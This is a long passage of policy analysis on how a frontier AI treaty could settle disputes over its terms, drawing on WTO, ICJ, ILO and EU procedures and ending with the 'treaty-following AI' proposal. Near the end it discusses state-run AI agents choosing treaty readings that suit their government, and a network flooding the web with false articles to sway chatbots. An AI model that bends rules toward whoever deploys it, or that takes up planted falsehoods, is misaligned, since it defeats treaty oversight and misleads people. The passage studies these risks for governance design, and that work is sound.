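The WTO's members have never adopted an official interpretation of its agreements. The European Communities asked for one in early 1999, during a dispute with the United States over banana imports. Europe had lost the case and changed its rules, but the United States thought the new rules were no better and wanted to retaliate. The WTO's text did not make clear whether a panel had to check the new rules first. The members discussed the request but took no action. In later cases, the countries involved usually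 agreed between themselves on the order of review and retaliation.

WTO members left most interpretation to the organization's Appellate Body. Three of its seven judges heard each appeal from the panels that first decided disputes. Their report took effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. A ruling formally bound only the countries in that case, but later panels usually followed it.

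One of the disputes that turned the United States against the Appellate Body concerned *zeroing*, a way of calculating whether a foreign company is dumping, which means selling goods abroad for less than at home. Suppose a pipe costs 100 dollars at home, and the company sells one abroad for 90 dollars and another for 110. On average, it is not dumping. An American official who used zeroing would count a margin of 10 dollars on the cheap sale and nothing on the expensive one, and could then impose a duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled that zeroing broke the WTO's anti-dumping agreement. The United States replied that the agreement required panels to accept any permissible reading by a national authority, and that the judges were inventing obligations its negotiators had never accepted.

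The Appellate Body's members served four-year terms, renewable once, but every appointment needed consensus. In 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of a South Korean member whose decisions it disliked, and from 2017 it blocked all appointments. By December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear a new appeal, and that member's term ended in November 2020. A country that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body with no members and leave the dispute unresolved. The European Union, China and some other WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

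WTO members have been unwilling to use their power under Article IX:2 to adopt interpretations, which requires broad agreement. The Appellate Body could rule without that agreement, but members had to appoint its judges by consensus. A frontier AI treaty with a strong body for answering questions of interpretation would have the same weakness if any one government could veto appointments.

### The International Court of Justice: dispute clauses

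By accepting a treaty's dispute clause, states can consent in advance to let the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, decide their disputes about the treaty. Article IX of the Genocide Convention, for example, lets one party sue another over the convention's interpretation, application or fulfilment. The Gambia used it to sue Myanmar in 2019.

The wording of such a clause can prevent a court from hearing a dispute. After the war of August 2008, Georgia sued Russia under the convention against racial discrimination, which lets the Court hear a dispute that the parties have not settled by negotiation. In 2011 the Court dismissed the case by ten votes to six because Georgia had not tried to negotiate about racial discrimination before suing. After more than two and a half years, Georgia still had no answer about what the convention required.

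The Court can act faster when it orders temporary measures. Ukraine sued Russia under the Genocide Convention two days after the invasion of February 2022, and the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations 18 days later. The order was binding, but Russia ignored it.

A judgment binds only the states in the case, but Article 63 of the Court's Statute lets any other party to the treaty join to argue about what the treaty means, and the Court's interpretation then binds that state too. The Court admitted 32 such states in Ukraine's case. In the invented dispute, country A could sue country B over the meaning of "training run". If countries C and D joined, the Court's interpretation would bind all four countries. The judge in A would still have to persuade A's government to sue, and would probably wait years for a final judgment.

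### Advisory opinions and the right to strike

The Court also gives advisory opinions, but neither states nor national courts can ask for them. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council may ask any legal question. Other UN organs and specialised agencies need the Assembly's authorisation and may ask only about matters within their own work. In 1996 the Court refused to tell the World Health Organization whether using nuclear weapons was lawful, because the question fell outside the agency's activities.

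A long dispute in the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for working conditions, shows how the procedure handles a disagreement over a treaty's wording. ILO Convention No. 87, from 1948, protects the freedom to form trade unions and employers' associations but does not mention strikes. The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) describes the dispute's history. A committee of independent experts that monitors ILO conventions suggested in 1959 that banning strikes might breach Convention No. 87, and by 1992 it considered strikes protected. Employers' representatives, who sit on the ILO's governing bodies alongside workers and governments, had objected since 1989 that the experts had no power to interpret the convention.

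In 2012, the argument over the right to strike stopped the committee that examines individual countries from discussing any cases. The committee later resumed its work but omitted the right from its conclusions. Eleven years of internal talks failed to resolve the dispute, according to Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law*.

Article 37 of the ILO's constitution sends any dispute about the meaning of an ILO convention to the ICJ "for decision". In November 2023 the ILO's Governing Body voted 33 to 21 to ask for an advisory opinion, according to CEBRI's *The Right to Strike*. One participant in the case objected that the Court would in effect be deciding a dispute between employers and workers without their consent. The Court saw no reason to refuse, since the ILO had used a procedure in its own constitution and nothing required it to exhaust internal talks first.

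The Governing Body had asked for an urgent answer, but the Court took thirty months, almost twice the average wait for a preliminary ruling in Luxembourg. Governments and organisations had until September 2024 to finish their written arguments. The Court held hearings in October 2025 and gave its opinion on 21 May 2026.

The Court found, by ten votes to four, that the convention protects the right to strike. The text gives unions the right to organise their "activities", and the judges thought the word's ordinary meaning could include strikes, since striking is one of the main ways unions defend their members. They found the drafting history inconclusive. According to Orlando Advocate's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*, a copy of a UN report, Judge Peter Tomka argued in dissent that the convention protects how unions are formed and run but not particular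 forms of action, and Judge Xue Hanqin accused the majority of "human rights advocacy".

How the International Court of Justice treated dissenting parties matters for any treaty with a supervisory body. A large majority of the parties had accepted the experts' reading, but because several had opposed it, the court held that the majority's practice did not count as the parties' agreement. It still used that practice to confirm a meaning it had reached by other means, and gave weight to the experts' views. If most parties to an AI treaty counted data generation and a few openly refused, the majority's practice could help persuade a court but would not settle the question.

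The Court answered only what the ILO had asked. An earlier draft of the request also included a question about whether the experts had the power to define the limits of the right to strike. The Governing Body removed that question before the vote, and the Court declined to put it back. The opinion therefore leaves open when a government may restrict a strike and who decides whether a restriction is excessive.

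The Los Angeles Times' *United Nations' top court says right to strike is protected* (2026) notes that the opinion is not legally binding, though unions can point out that the ILO's constitution refers to a "decision". UN News (2026) reported that the Governing Body was due to consider how to respond in November 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) calls the opinion a turning point but probably not the end of the discussion. Unions have begun to use it in their own countries. In December 2026, a Philippine labour coalition cited it when asking Congress to stop employers from dismissing or suing peaceful strikers, according to Daily Tribune's *Labor group seeks stronger protection for striking workers* (2026).

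### Schwebel's proposal

Stephen Schwebel, an American judge at the ICJ, suggested opening this advisory procedure to national judges in *Preliminary Rulings by the International Court of Justice at the Instance of National Courts* (1988). A national court would send a question of international law to a UN committee, which would ask the Court for an advisory opinion. Going through a committee was meant to avoid amending the UN Charter, because an amendment must be ratified by two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The General Assembly already had a committee that could take UN staff employment disputes to the Court in a similar way.

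The idea raised several objections, and states never adopted it. The committee would presumably consist of governments, which could hold back questions that embarrassed them. Foreign ministries would lose control over which of their legal positions came before the ICJ. If a company sued in New York over property another country had seized, an American judge's question could also lead the ICJ to assess that country's conduct without its consent. The national court would have to suspend its case for a year or more, and would then receive an answer it was free to ignore.

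None of these objections is decisive, since the EFTA Court functions even though its answers are advisory, and the ICJ has given opinions on sensitive disputes. A treaty could also meet the objection about consent by requiring parties to accept references when they join. But governments saw little to gain. The General Assembly abolished its committee on staff cases in 1995. In 1999 Schwebel, by then the Court's president, suggested a more modest version that would let other international tribunals ask the Court for advisory opinions, but states did not adopt that either.

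### What happens if the parties stay deadlocked?

Suppose countries A and B have talked for a year and still disagree about whether generating data is part of a training run. The next step depends on the procedure in their treaty.

| Procedure | If A and B still disagree |
|---|---|
| Joint commission, as in the ABM Treaty | Each country applies its own reading. |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The Conference can adopt a reading by a two-thirds vote, but B can deny that it is bound. A can take B to the ICJ only if B agrees. |
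| Seabed Disputes Chamber | The agency's Council or Assembly can ask for an opinion. A quarter of the members can force a request about a proposal before the Assembly, which must then delay its vote. |
| WTO interpretation | Nothing changes unless three-fourths of the members support one reading. |
| WTO dispute settlement | A panel can rule against B, but B can block the result by appealing to the empty Appellate Body. |
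| ICJ dispute clause | A can sue without B's further consent, and the judgment binds both. |
| ICJ advisory opinion | An authorised organisation can ask despite B's objections, but the answer does not formally bind B. |

Only the ICJ dispute clause would give A a binding answer that B could not veto, but B could have refused that clause when it joined the treaty. The advisory procedures are easier to accept because their answers are not binding. They would still give the judge in A an independent interpretation to cite, if the organisation asked the question and the case could wait for the answer.

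## Who could refer questions under a frontier AI treaty, and which questions?

No treaty limiting AI has included a preliminary reference procedure, so the drafters of a frontier AI treaty would have to decide who could refer questions and which ones. Nobody appears to have proposed such a procedure in detail. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, observe that most proposals for new AI institutions leave out detailed questions of treaty design. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists draft treaties by the campaign group PauseAI, by Tolga Bilge, and by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, each of which would create a new international body. The closest equivalent to a reference procedure is still the division in the draft by Scher and colleagues that answers questions about restricted research. The Council of Europe convention offers no practical experience either because,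 according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), it contains no duties aimed at general-purpose AI.

### Where the questions would come up

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, some national decisions would depend on disputed words. For example, an authority that licenses a training run has to count the run's operations. The draft counts the operations in the number format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer performs 6 × 10²³ operations on 32-bit numbers. If "equivalent" depends on the number of bits, each operation counts as two, and the run exceeds the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If one operation counts as one in any format, the run is legal. The draft uses bit length to compare chips but gives no conversion rate for training runs.

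Licensing would probably produce more questions than any other activity. Training runs above 10²² FLOP need approval, a threshold that 16 H100 chips can reach in about a week.

Counting chips raises similar problems. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility. Ten of Nvidia's H200 chips have the computing capacity of ten H100s, but their 1,410 gigabytes of memory exceed the 1,280 of 16 H100s. The rule seems to cover them, although the draft defines an "H100-equivalent" only as a unit of computing capacity. The question is harder if two companies each keep ten H100s in the same building, because the draft treats chips in one place as a cluster but doesn't specify whether they must have the same owner.

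Export officials would have to classify machines that can make several kinds of chip. The draft requires the consent of the whole Executive Council to sell "AI chip manufacturing equipment" to another party, but doesn't restrict sales between parties of equipment for other advanced chips. The same lithography machine may print both phone chips and AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced type, so a Dutch official might have to decide whether the restriction depends on the machine's capabilities or the buyer's plans for it.

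The draft also requires each party to punish restricted research, so criminal courts would have to decide what the term covers. A similar issue arose under the Chemical Weapons Convention when American prosecutors used the statute that implements it against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the door and mailbox of her husband's lover. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover her conduct. It relied on the balance of power between the federal government and the states, and said it did not need to interpret the convention. If the convention had included a reference procedure, the justices could have asked whether "chemical weapon" included such a minor attack.

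Developers would sue over refused licences, and employees over dismissals. The draft protects whistleblowers and voids any contract term that would stop them from reporting violations. If an engineer reports an unlicensed run and her employer dismisses her for breaking a confidentiality agreement, an employment court may have to decide whether the run needed a licence. A government could hardly foresee every such private lawsuit.

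An AI treaty should limit references to its detailed obligations and to protocols that the referring body's own state has accepted. Villalobos and Maas recommend a treaty with detailed rules where states already agree and general commitments elsewhere, which later protocols would develop. Under such a treaty, a court could use the answer to a question about a chip count, but a question about a general commitment to share the benefits of AI would invite the answering body to write rules that states had left to a later protocol.

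### Four possible referring bodies

Courts, regulators, government AI institutes and inspectors would all come across these questions. The table compares the four groups, assuming the treaty gives them no special protection.

| Body | Independence from its government | Technical skill | Access to secret material | Chance of having a real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | High in some countries, low in others | Low without experts | Depends on national procedure | High if people can sue or face prosecution |
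| AI regulator | Usually low | High | Good | Very high |
| AI safety or security institute | Usually low | Very high | Good, but often depends on developers' consent | Low |
| Inspector | Independent of the inspected state, but perhaps not of the sending state | High | Very good at the site | High, but usually about facts |

**Courts** are the most independent of the four where a government can't remove judges for unwelcome decisions. American federal judges serve for life, and senior British judges are nearly as secure. In China, the Communist Party leads the courts, and judges unsure about a sensitive case can ask a higher court for instructions. A question about a security treaty would probably go to the Supreme People's Court, which would be unlikely to send it abroad without the leadership's approval. If the EU joined the treaty, it would become part of EU law, and national courts would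 send their questions about it to the EU's Court of Justice. The treaty would therefore need to let that court refer questions.

Judges know little about training models, but they can hear experts, and they need less expertise to ask what a treaty term means than to decide how many operations took place. Secrecy is a bigger problem. A 2013 law lets British courts examine secret evidence in closed hearings, where a security-cleared lawyer represents the excluded party's interests. American courts have a procedure for classified evidence in criminal trials, but in civil cases the government can withhold evidence as a state secret, which sometimes ends the case.

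*Treaty-Following AI* notes that American courts have sometimes weighed the elements of treaty interpretation differently from the Vienna rules. American and British judges also tend to apply the national statute that implements a treaty rather than the treaty itself. A frontier AI treaty should therefore let a court refer a question whenever the meaning of the national statute depends on the treaty. Otherwise, a court could avoid referral by treating every dispute as a question of domestic law.

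**Regulators** would encounter most questions first, often before a training run has started. No American federal agency licenses training runs, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of AI chips. The Cyberspace Administration of China registers generative AI services offered to the public. In the EU, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to fine the developers of these models since August 2026, and would probably also represent the EU in talks about the treaty. Britain has no general AI regulator.

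These bodies belong to the executive or answer to political leaders, so they would fail the EU's test for a court or tribunal, which requires independence. But the Andean Tribunal accepted a question from Colombia's intellectual property agency, and an AI treaty could copy that more generous rule. A regulator is unlikely to ask a question that would embarrass its government, but it might ask many others, because an official who doesn't know how to count 32-bit operations would benefit from an answer.

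**AI safety and security institutes** have the best technical knowledge but usually make no regulatory decisions. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests models by agreement with their developers. Its American counterpart, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, also works largely through voluntary agreements. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, is a network of research institutions, not a regulator.

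An institute has no cases to decide, so its questions would mostly be hypothetical. It would be more useful as an expert helping a court describe the technology accurately, though the court should still check the institute's independence. The American centre and the export control bureau belong to the same department, so an exporter suing the bureau might reasonably object to treating the centre as a neutral expert.

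**Inspectors** are the only candidates that the inspected state does not employ. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors work in each other's data centres but answer to their own governments. They could therefore refer questions that the host government would rather avoid, but they are hardly neutral. They also have little reason to refer a question, because either inspector can refuse to approve the run, and a detailed question could reveal what they saw at a secret site.

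Courts should probably be able to refer questions in any case that depends on the treaty, and regulators when they are about to decide a particular application. Inspectors could send questions through the head of the treaty's technical body, who would remove details that identify the site. Institutes don't need a separate right to refer questions. This arrangement would cover most disputes between a developer and an honest regulator, but it would help much less when the government itself wants the wrong answer.

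### When the government may be the violator

In the Andean trade mark cases, a company usually challenged a government agency, and the court's answer posed little risk to the government. Under a security treaty, the government itself may be breaking the rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats sophisticated, well-resourced states as the main threat to such agreements. If a defence ministry trains a model above the limit, the regulator and the experts at the institute will be employees of the same government, and the contractor that runs the data centre will not want to sue its best customer.

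Existing law also helps governments keep cases out of court. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of the export control bureau's decisions from the usual rules on judicial review. Chinese law excludes lawsuits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. British courts generally can't enforce a treaty that Parliament has not made part of domestic law, and the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A frontier AI treaty would affect these same areas, so if it relied on ordinary national procedure, the disputes that most worried other states might never reach a judge.

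Sometimes a government interprets a treaty without making a decision that anyone can challenge in court. When the Reagan administration announced its broad reading of the ABM Treaty, no regulator had refused a licence and no company had a reason to sue, so no American court had a case in which to interpret the treaty. A government could similarly adopt a convenient reading of "training run" and never publish it.

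A reference procedure is useful when a government acts on a doubtful reading of the treaty that it is prepared to defend in public, as country B does in the invented dispute, but the procedure can't expose a secret programme.

### What if a government does not want to ask?

The treaty could give private parties the right to ask a court or regulator to refer a question. If the court or regulator refused, it would have to give reasons, and the party could complain to a supervisor outside the country. Such a complaint helped Procter & Gamble when an Ecuadorian court refused to refer a question to the Andean Tribunal.

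Referrals take time, so the regulator's order should stay in force until the question is answered, unless a court finds good reason to lift it. A larger problem is that a developer who benefits from B's loose reading won't request a referral. The treaty could extend the right to rival developers, who have the money and the motive to object. But they might use the case to slow down a competitor or learn its trade secrets, so they should not automatically see the evidence.

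The treaty could also require a regulator to refer a question before departing from another party's published reading. Suppose A's regulator publishes a reasoned order that counts data generation. B's regulator would then have to refer the question before licensing a run on the opposite view. This would catch the disagreement early, and B's government could not easily claim that it had never noticed. But whoever publishes first could delay everyone else, and a government might issue a stream of strict readings just to stall its rivals. To prevent this, only readings adopted in real cases should trigger the duty, and B should be able to issue a provisional decision if no answer arrives by a fixed deadline. The duty also would not catch decisions that B keeps secret.

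If an AI treaty let other states refer questions, A's government could ask what "training run" means even if no court or regulator in B ever opened a case. The EU once allowed such referrals on asylum and immigration, as Brussels Report notes.

Governments could abuse this right too, by asking questions mainly to embarrass a rival or to learn about its secret projects. The answering body would also have no national judge to establish the facts. The treaty could reduce these risks by requiring the referring government to show that two parties had applied the rule differently, or that one had publicly announced a reading that others rejected. It could also bar the answering body from demanding details of particular sites.

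Arbitrators could also refer questions if states used arbitration to settle their disputes. Kluwer Arbitration Blog describes clauses providing for such referrals in the EU's association agreement with Moldova and in Britain's withdrawal agreement. Unlike a national regulator, an arbitration panel would not answer to the government accused of a violation. But a panel could refer a question only after one state had started a case against another, which governments often avoid for diplomatic reasons.

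Requests by other states seem necessary in a security treaty, despite the risk of abuse, because none of the other options works when a government controls every national body and nobody has started a case. The private right and the duty to refer would be more useful in ordinary licensing disputes, where they could settle a question before governments got involved.

### Drafting the question from the invented case

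The judge in country A has to decide whether 7 × 10²³ FLOP spent on generating data count towards the 10²⁴ limit. She could refer the question in this form:

> Does "training run", in the article that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, include the computation a developer uses to generate unpublished training data for that run with a separate model?

The question identifies the disputed term and includes the facts that might affect its meaning. It specifies unpublished data because a reasonable rule might treat public data differently, as the European Commission's guidelines do. The judge still decides whether this developer generated its data for this run. B's regulator can also use the answer, because the question doesn't depend on A's law or the developer's identity.

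The judge should explain in the accompanying request that the run is legal if generation doesn't count and illegal if it does, and set out the two regulators' readings. She doesn't need to send the developer's logs or the location of its data centres outside A, because the answering body can interpret the term without them. She also has little reason to ask whether the compute used to train the data-generating model counts. The answer is unlikely to affect the result, because the run is already over the limit if generation counts.

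A less careful judge might ask for a finding of fact:

> Did the developer exceed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP?

To answer the question, the central body would have to examine chip records and decide whether to believe them, which is the national court's job. The question also doesn't separate the legal disagreement from the factual one. If the answer were simply "yes", B's regulator wouldn't know whether generated data counted or whether the developer had understated its chip use.

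Another version asks for a new limit:

> How much training data may a developer generate before the computation counts towards the limit?

The invented treaty contains no allowance for small amounts of generated data. The American export rule had a ten per cent threshold because its drafters wrote one. If the answering body chose its own figure, it would be amending the treaty rather than interpreting it. The judge could instead ask whether the treaty exempts small amounts at all. If the answer was no, only the parties could add an exemption.

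## Who would answer, how quickly, and with what force?

The judge in country A needs someone to answer her question about data generation. The treaty could give that job to a standing court, a panel of lawyers and technical experts, or a council of governments. A panel looks like the best choice for a frontier AI treaty, because it could work quickly without letting governments judge their own dispute. But it would need firm rules about empty seats and about training runs under way while it deliberates.

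### Court, panel or council?

| | Standing court | Expert panel | Council of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Full-time judges with long terms | Part-time lawyers and engineers, available at short notice | Each member government sends a representative |
| Voting | Majority | Majority | Consensus or majority |
| Deadlock | An odd number of judges, or a casting vote | An odd number of members | No answer unless the treaty supplies one |
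| Secret evidence | Closed hearings, if the court's rules allow them | Cleared members can read it on site | Governments share what they choose |

**A standing court** is the most independent of the three if no single government can block its judges. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect the International Court of Justice's 15 judges for nine-year terms, and the permanent members have no veto over their election. The Court's president can break a tie. In 1996 the judges split seven to seven on whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake, and the president cast the deciding vote for an opinion that the Court could not reach a definite conclusion.

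The EU's governments must all agree on each judge of their Court of Justice, and seats can stay empty for a long time. Gaudissart, reviewing the Court's work in 2025, notes that one judge who left in February 2024 still had no successor. Another died in June 2024, and the governments took a year to replace him. A court with more than 25 other judges can cope with such vacancies, but a small AI court might not be able to sit. Full-time judges would also be hard to justify for a handful of questions a year.

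**An expert panel** could borrow its appointment rules from the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two governments set up in 1981 under the deal that ended the hostage crisis. Each government appoints three of the nine members, and those six choose the other three. If they can't agree, an outside authority chooses. In 1984 two of the Iranian members physically attacked a Swedish colleague, but Iran replaced them and the tribunal went back to work. It has closed more than 3,900 cases.

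For an AI treaty, the United States and China might each appoint two members of a seven-member panel, with the other three coming from other countries. Neither side could then win a vote without the support of at least two members it had not appointed. Members should stay until their successors arrive, and an outside official should fill any seat that stays empty for 60 days. Lawyers should hold the majority, because engineers may assume that the treaty uses words like "training" the way a laboratory does.

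**A council of governments** needs no appointments, and its members can change the treaty if they dislike what it says. It is also the body most likely to give no answer, because A and B would each have a vote or an ally. If the council did not agree within 14 days, the treaty could send the question to a panel.

Secret evidence is a problem for all of these bodies. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain refused to give the International Court of Justice naval orders it considered secret, and in 1949 the Court declined to hold the refusal against Britain. Since 2015, the rules of the EU's General Court have let it rely, in exceptional cases, on security material the other side has not seen. A council's members would have their own intelligence services, but also reasons to hide or exaggerate what those services found.

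A question about what an agreement means rarely depends on secret information. If B argued that inspectors could never separate data generation from a model's ordinary work, the panel's engineers could test the claim on a public model. If the panel needed real logs, two members with security clearance could read them on site and report only the answer to an agreed question.

### How fast is fast enough?

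Even the EU's urgent references are slow compared with how often frontier developers release models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*, 2026) and launched Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026).

| Event | Approximate days |
|---|---|
| Deadline to acknowledge a concern in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 1.5 |
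| Deadline to explain the conduct in the same draft | 5 |
| 6 × 10²³ FLOP of training on 1,000 H100 chips | 14 |
| Gap between Anthropic's two September releases | 21 |
| Life of an emergency threshold change in the draft | 30 |
| Urgent EU reference, 2025 average | 103 |
| Expedited EU reference, 2025 average | 225 |
| Ordinary EU reference, 2025 average | 514 |

The gap between releases is a rough guide, since a company may train several models at once and test each for months. For a treaty that limits training, the length of a training run matters more. By that measure, even an urgent EU reference is too slow, taking about seven times as long as a run. The faster procedures are also hard to get. From 2021 to 2025, the Court of Justice granted 15 requests for expedited treatment, including a few in other kinds of case, and refused 159, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

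Some tribunals are much quicker. The Court of Arbitration for Sport sends arbitrators to each Olympic Games, and its rules call for a decision within 24 hours of an application. The arbitrators can decide this quickly because they are already on site and usually have to decide whether one athlete may compete. A treaty panel would have a harder job, but it could avoid some of the EU's delays by working in two languages instead of 24 and giving governments two weeks to comment instead of two months.

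Thirty days seems a reasonable target for an answer, though an ambitious one, since the EFTA Court takes about eight months even with a light caseload. Thirty days is still twice as long as the hypothetical training run, so the treaty also needs a rule that applies until the answer arrives.

### Stop or continue in the meantime?

If the developer must stop while the question is pending, it bears the cost. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so a thousand of these chips would cost about $31 million. If the chips lose their value evenly over five years, leaving them idle wastes about $17,000 a day. The developer could reduce this loss by using them for permitted work, such as running existing models. The delay itself could cost more if a competitor got ahead.

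If the run continues, the other countries bear the risk, because the model will already exist if the panel later rules the run illegal. Inspectors could lock up the model's parameters, but someone could copy them first, and the developer would keep what it had learned from the run. A fund could compensate a developer for idle chips, but nobody can compensate other states for that risk in the same way.

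A stricter rule therefore makes sense during the wait, but the developer could keep training until the run reached the limit under the strictest reading, then save the model and pause. Training can resume from a saved copy, so a mistaken pause would delay the work but not destroy it. The rule would have to apply in every country, or A's developers would pause while B's continued.

A regulator could announce an absurdly strict reading to freeze its rivals, so the panel should be able to dismiss such a case within two days. In any other case, it should give a *provisional reading* within a week, which would apply everywhere until the full answer. In choosing the provisional reading, the panel would consider which reading was more plausible and which mistake would be harder to undo. Its members might feel committed to their first view, so the treaty should require fresh reasons for the final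 answer and let them change their minds.

The treaty should also specify who pays if the pause proves unnecessary. English courts usually require a private party seeking an interim injunction to promise to cover the other side's losses, but they often excuse public authorities that are enforcing the law. An AI treaty could do the same, so that a rival developer that asked for the pause would risk having to pay, while a regulator could enforce the treaty without risking its budget each time.

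### How binding should the answer be?

An **advisory answer** would be the easiest for governments to accept. The judge in A could follow it, but B's regulator could ignore the panel and keep approving the same runs. The EFTA Court's advice works well among three countries that trust each other and have little to gain from defying it. Parties to a frontier AI treaty would lack that trust and have more to gain from defiance.

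With a **binding answer**, B would break the treaty if it kept to its old reading. It might do so anyway, but it could no longer claim that the point was unsettled. But a bad answer would be hard to correct. If the panel misunderstood a training method, the governments would need an amendment, and national parliaments might take years to ratify it.

Under a third design, an answer **binds unless the parties jointly override it**. Under the Vienna rules, the parties can already agree unanimously on an authentic interpretation, so the override gives them no new power over the treaty's meaning, but it confirms that they may correct the panel. The design also changes the effect of a deadlock. If the United States and China disagreed, the panel's answer would stay in force, whereas their disagreement would probably deadlock the Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

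NAFTA shows both the use and the danger of such a power. Its Free Trade Commission could issue interpretations that bound the tribunals hearing investors' claims against governments. In April 2001, one of these tribunals ruled against Canada in a case brought by an American timber company, Pope & Talbot, and read the promise of "fair and equitable treatment" broadly. Less than four months later, while the tribunal was still working out the damages, the three governments issued a narrower reading. The tribunal wrote that their note looked more like an amendment than an interpretation, but that Canada lost even under the narrower reading.

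An AI treaty should therefore let the parties override an answer for the future without changing the result of a case already before a court. Every party should have to agree to the override. If the United States and China could override an answer by themselves, they could relax a limit for their own developers and leave the other parties bound by terms they had not agreed to.

### Changing the number instead

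A government could avoid some arguments about meaning by changing the compute threshold. Scher and colleagues expect the threshold will need to change, because better algorithms and data make models trained with the same compute more capable each year. Their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is already close to the frontier of openly released models. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. If an official can lower the limit when training becomes more efficient, a regulator has less reason to stretch the word "training" to catch a dangerous run. An official with power over the technical annex could also add a line specifying how to count 32-bit operations.

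But that power would produce its own disputes. Suppose the official announces that generated data now counts towards the limit. B would object that the official has power over the number, and that only the parties can change the rule about what to count. Or suppose the official lowers the limit to 5 × 10²³ FLOP when a developer has already used 6 × 10²³ on a run that was legal when it began. The developer can't undo the computation, so the treaty has to specify whether a new limit applies to runs already under way.

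The 1946 whaling treaty lets the International Whaling Commission change catch limits by a three-quarters majority, but requires the changes to rest on scientific findings. In 1982 the Commission set the limits for commercial whaling at zero. Whaling countries argued that the Commission had exceeded its powers because its scientists had never recommended a total ban. The treaty also lets a country opt out of a change by objecting within a fixed period, and Norway still hunts whales under its objection.

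A similar right to object would ruin a compute limit, because the country with the largest planned training run would use it. An AI treaty would do better to state how far and how often the official may move the threshold, and to let national courts ask the panel whether a change was within those bounds. The panel would decide whether the official had the power to make the change, but not whether 5 × 10²³ was a wise number. A council of governments that had approved the change would be a poor judge of whether the official had that power.

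### Could AI agents read the treaty themselves?

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi propose that a state's AI agents, meaning systems that can pursue a goal with little supervision, should follow its instructions unless an action would breach a designated treaty. The proposal is part of a wider field that uses law to guide how AI systems behave. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) explores this field.

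Before acting, the agent would write out its reasoning. It would look for treaty provisions that its plan might breach, consider the plausible readings, and consult other rules or past rulings if the text was unclear. It would then estimate the risk of a breach and refuse if it was higher than the treaty allowed. If B's government told such an agent to manage the hypothetical training run, the agent would have to decide whether data generation counted before it started the chips.

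Maas and Olasunkanmi see nothing in the Vienna rules that stops an AI agent from interpreting a treaty to control its own conduct, though its reading would bind nobody else. They expect more trouble with the evidence those rules require. Negotiating records can be secret, and a state could fill the internet with false material about how the parties apply the treaty, which models might learn from. The article cites a pro-Russian network that published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false claims at least a third of the time.

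A more basic problem is that each state's agents may be loyal to that state. When a text has several defensible readings, they may look for one that suits their government, as its lawyers would, rather than the best one, as a neutral judge would. Maas and Olasunkanmi think states are unlikely to deploy agents that ignore their interests entirely. A's agents would then probably count data generation and B's would not, so the dispute would remain.

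They suggest writing special rules for the agents to reduce this problem. Under the Vienna rule on special meanings, a treaty could define words that have no settled legal definition, such as "self-replication". It could also require agents to treat the behaviour of other treaty-following agents as evidence of how the parties apply the treaty. That might make the agents' readings converge and would make false material on the internet less useful, although they could all settle on the same wrong reading.

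The treaty could also create a special court or arbitral body whose rulings the agents would use. It could rule on real incidents and on hypothetical cases, and the hypothetical cases would expose ambiguities before an agent met them. Maas and Olasunkanmi mention the law of the sea tribunal and the Whaling Commission as precedents, and the WTO's Appellate Body as both a precedent and a warning. They want a legitimate human interpreter to keep final authority, so that an agent doesn't act on some bizarre reading of its own, though they acknowledge that this interpreter could drift away from what the parties intended. The proposal therefore still needs a body to settle questions of interpretation.

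### How well do models reason about law?

The experiments that *Treaty-Following AI* cites are more encouraging about results than about method. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, an international law contest for students. The judges gave them average to superior marks but found the legal analysis weaker than the writing. In another test, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models how to identify customary international law. The models described the correct method but had not used it, relying instead on sources such as reports by non-profit groups. *Mind The Gap* (2026) points out that the treaty-following proposal assumes an agent can "reflect" on a legal question. An agent's written reasoning is weak evidence that it has done so.

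Models seem less swayed by sympathy than people. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent, and whether the defendant was sympathetic had little effect on its decisions. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made legal errors in a test about which state's law applied.

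The strongest recent result comes from contracts. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked language models, experienced lawyers and lay people to predict it. The models were right 88 per cent of the time, the lawyers 59 per cent and the lay people about half the time. The method gives researchers a correct answer to check against, which is rare in legal interpretation. Arbel and Hoffman suggest trying it on treaties.

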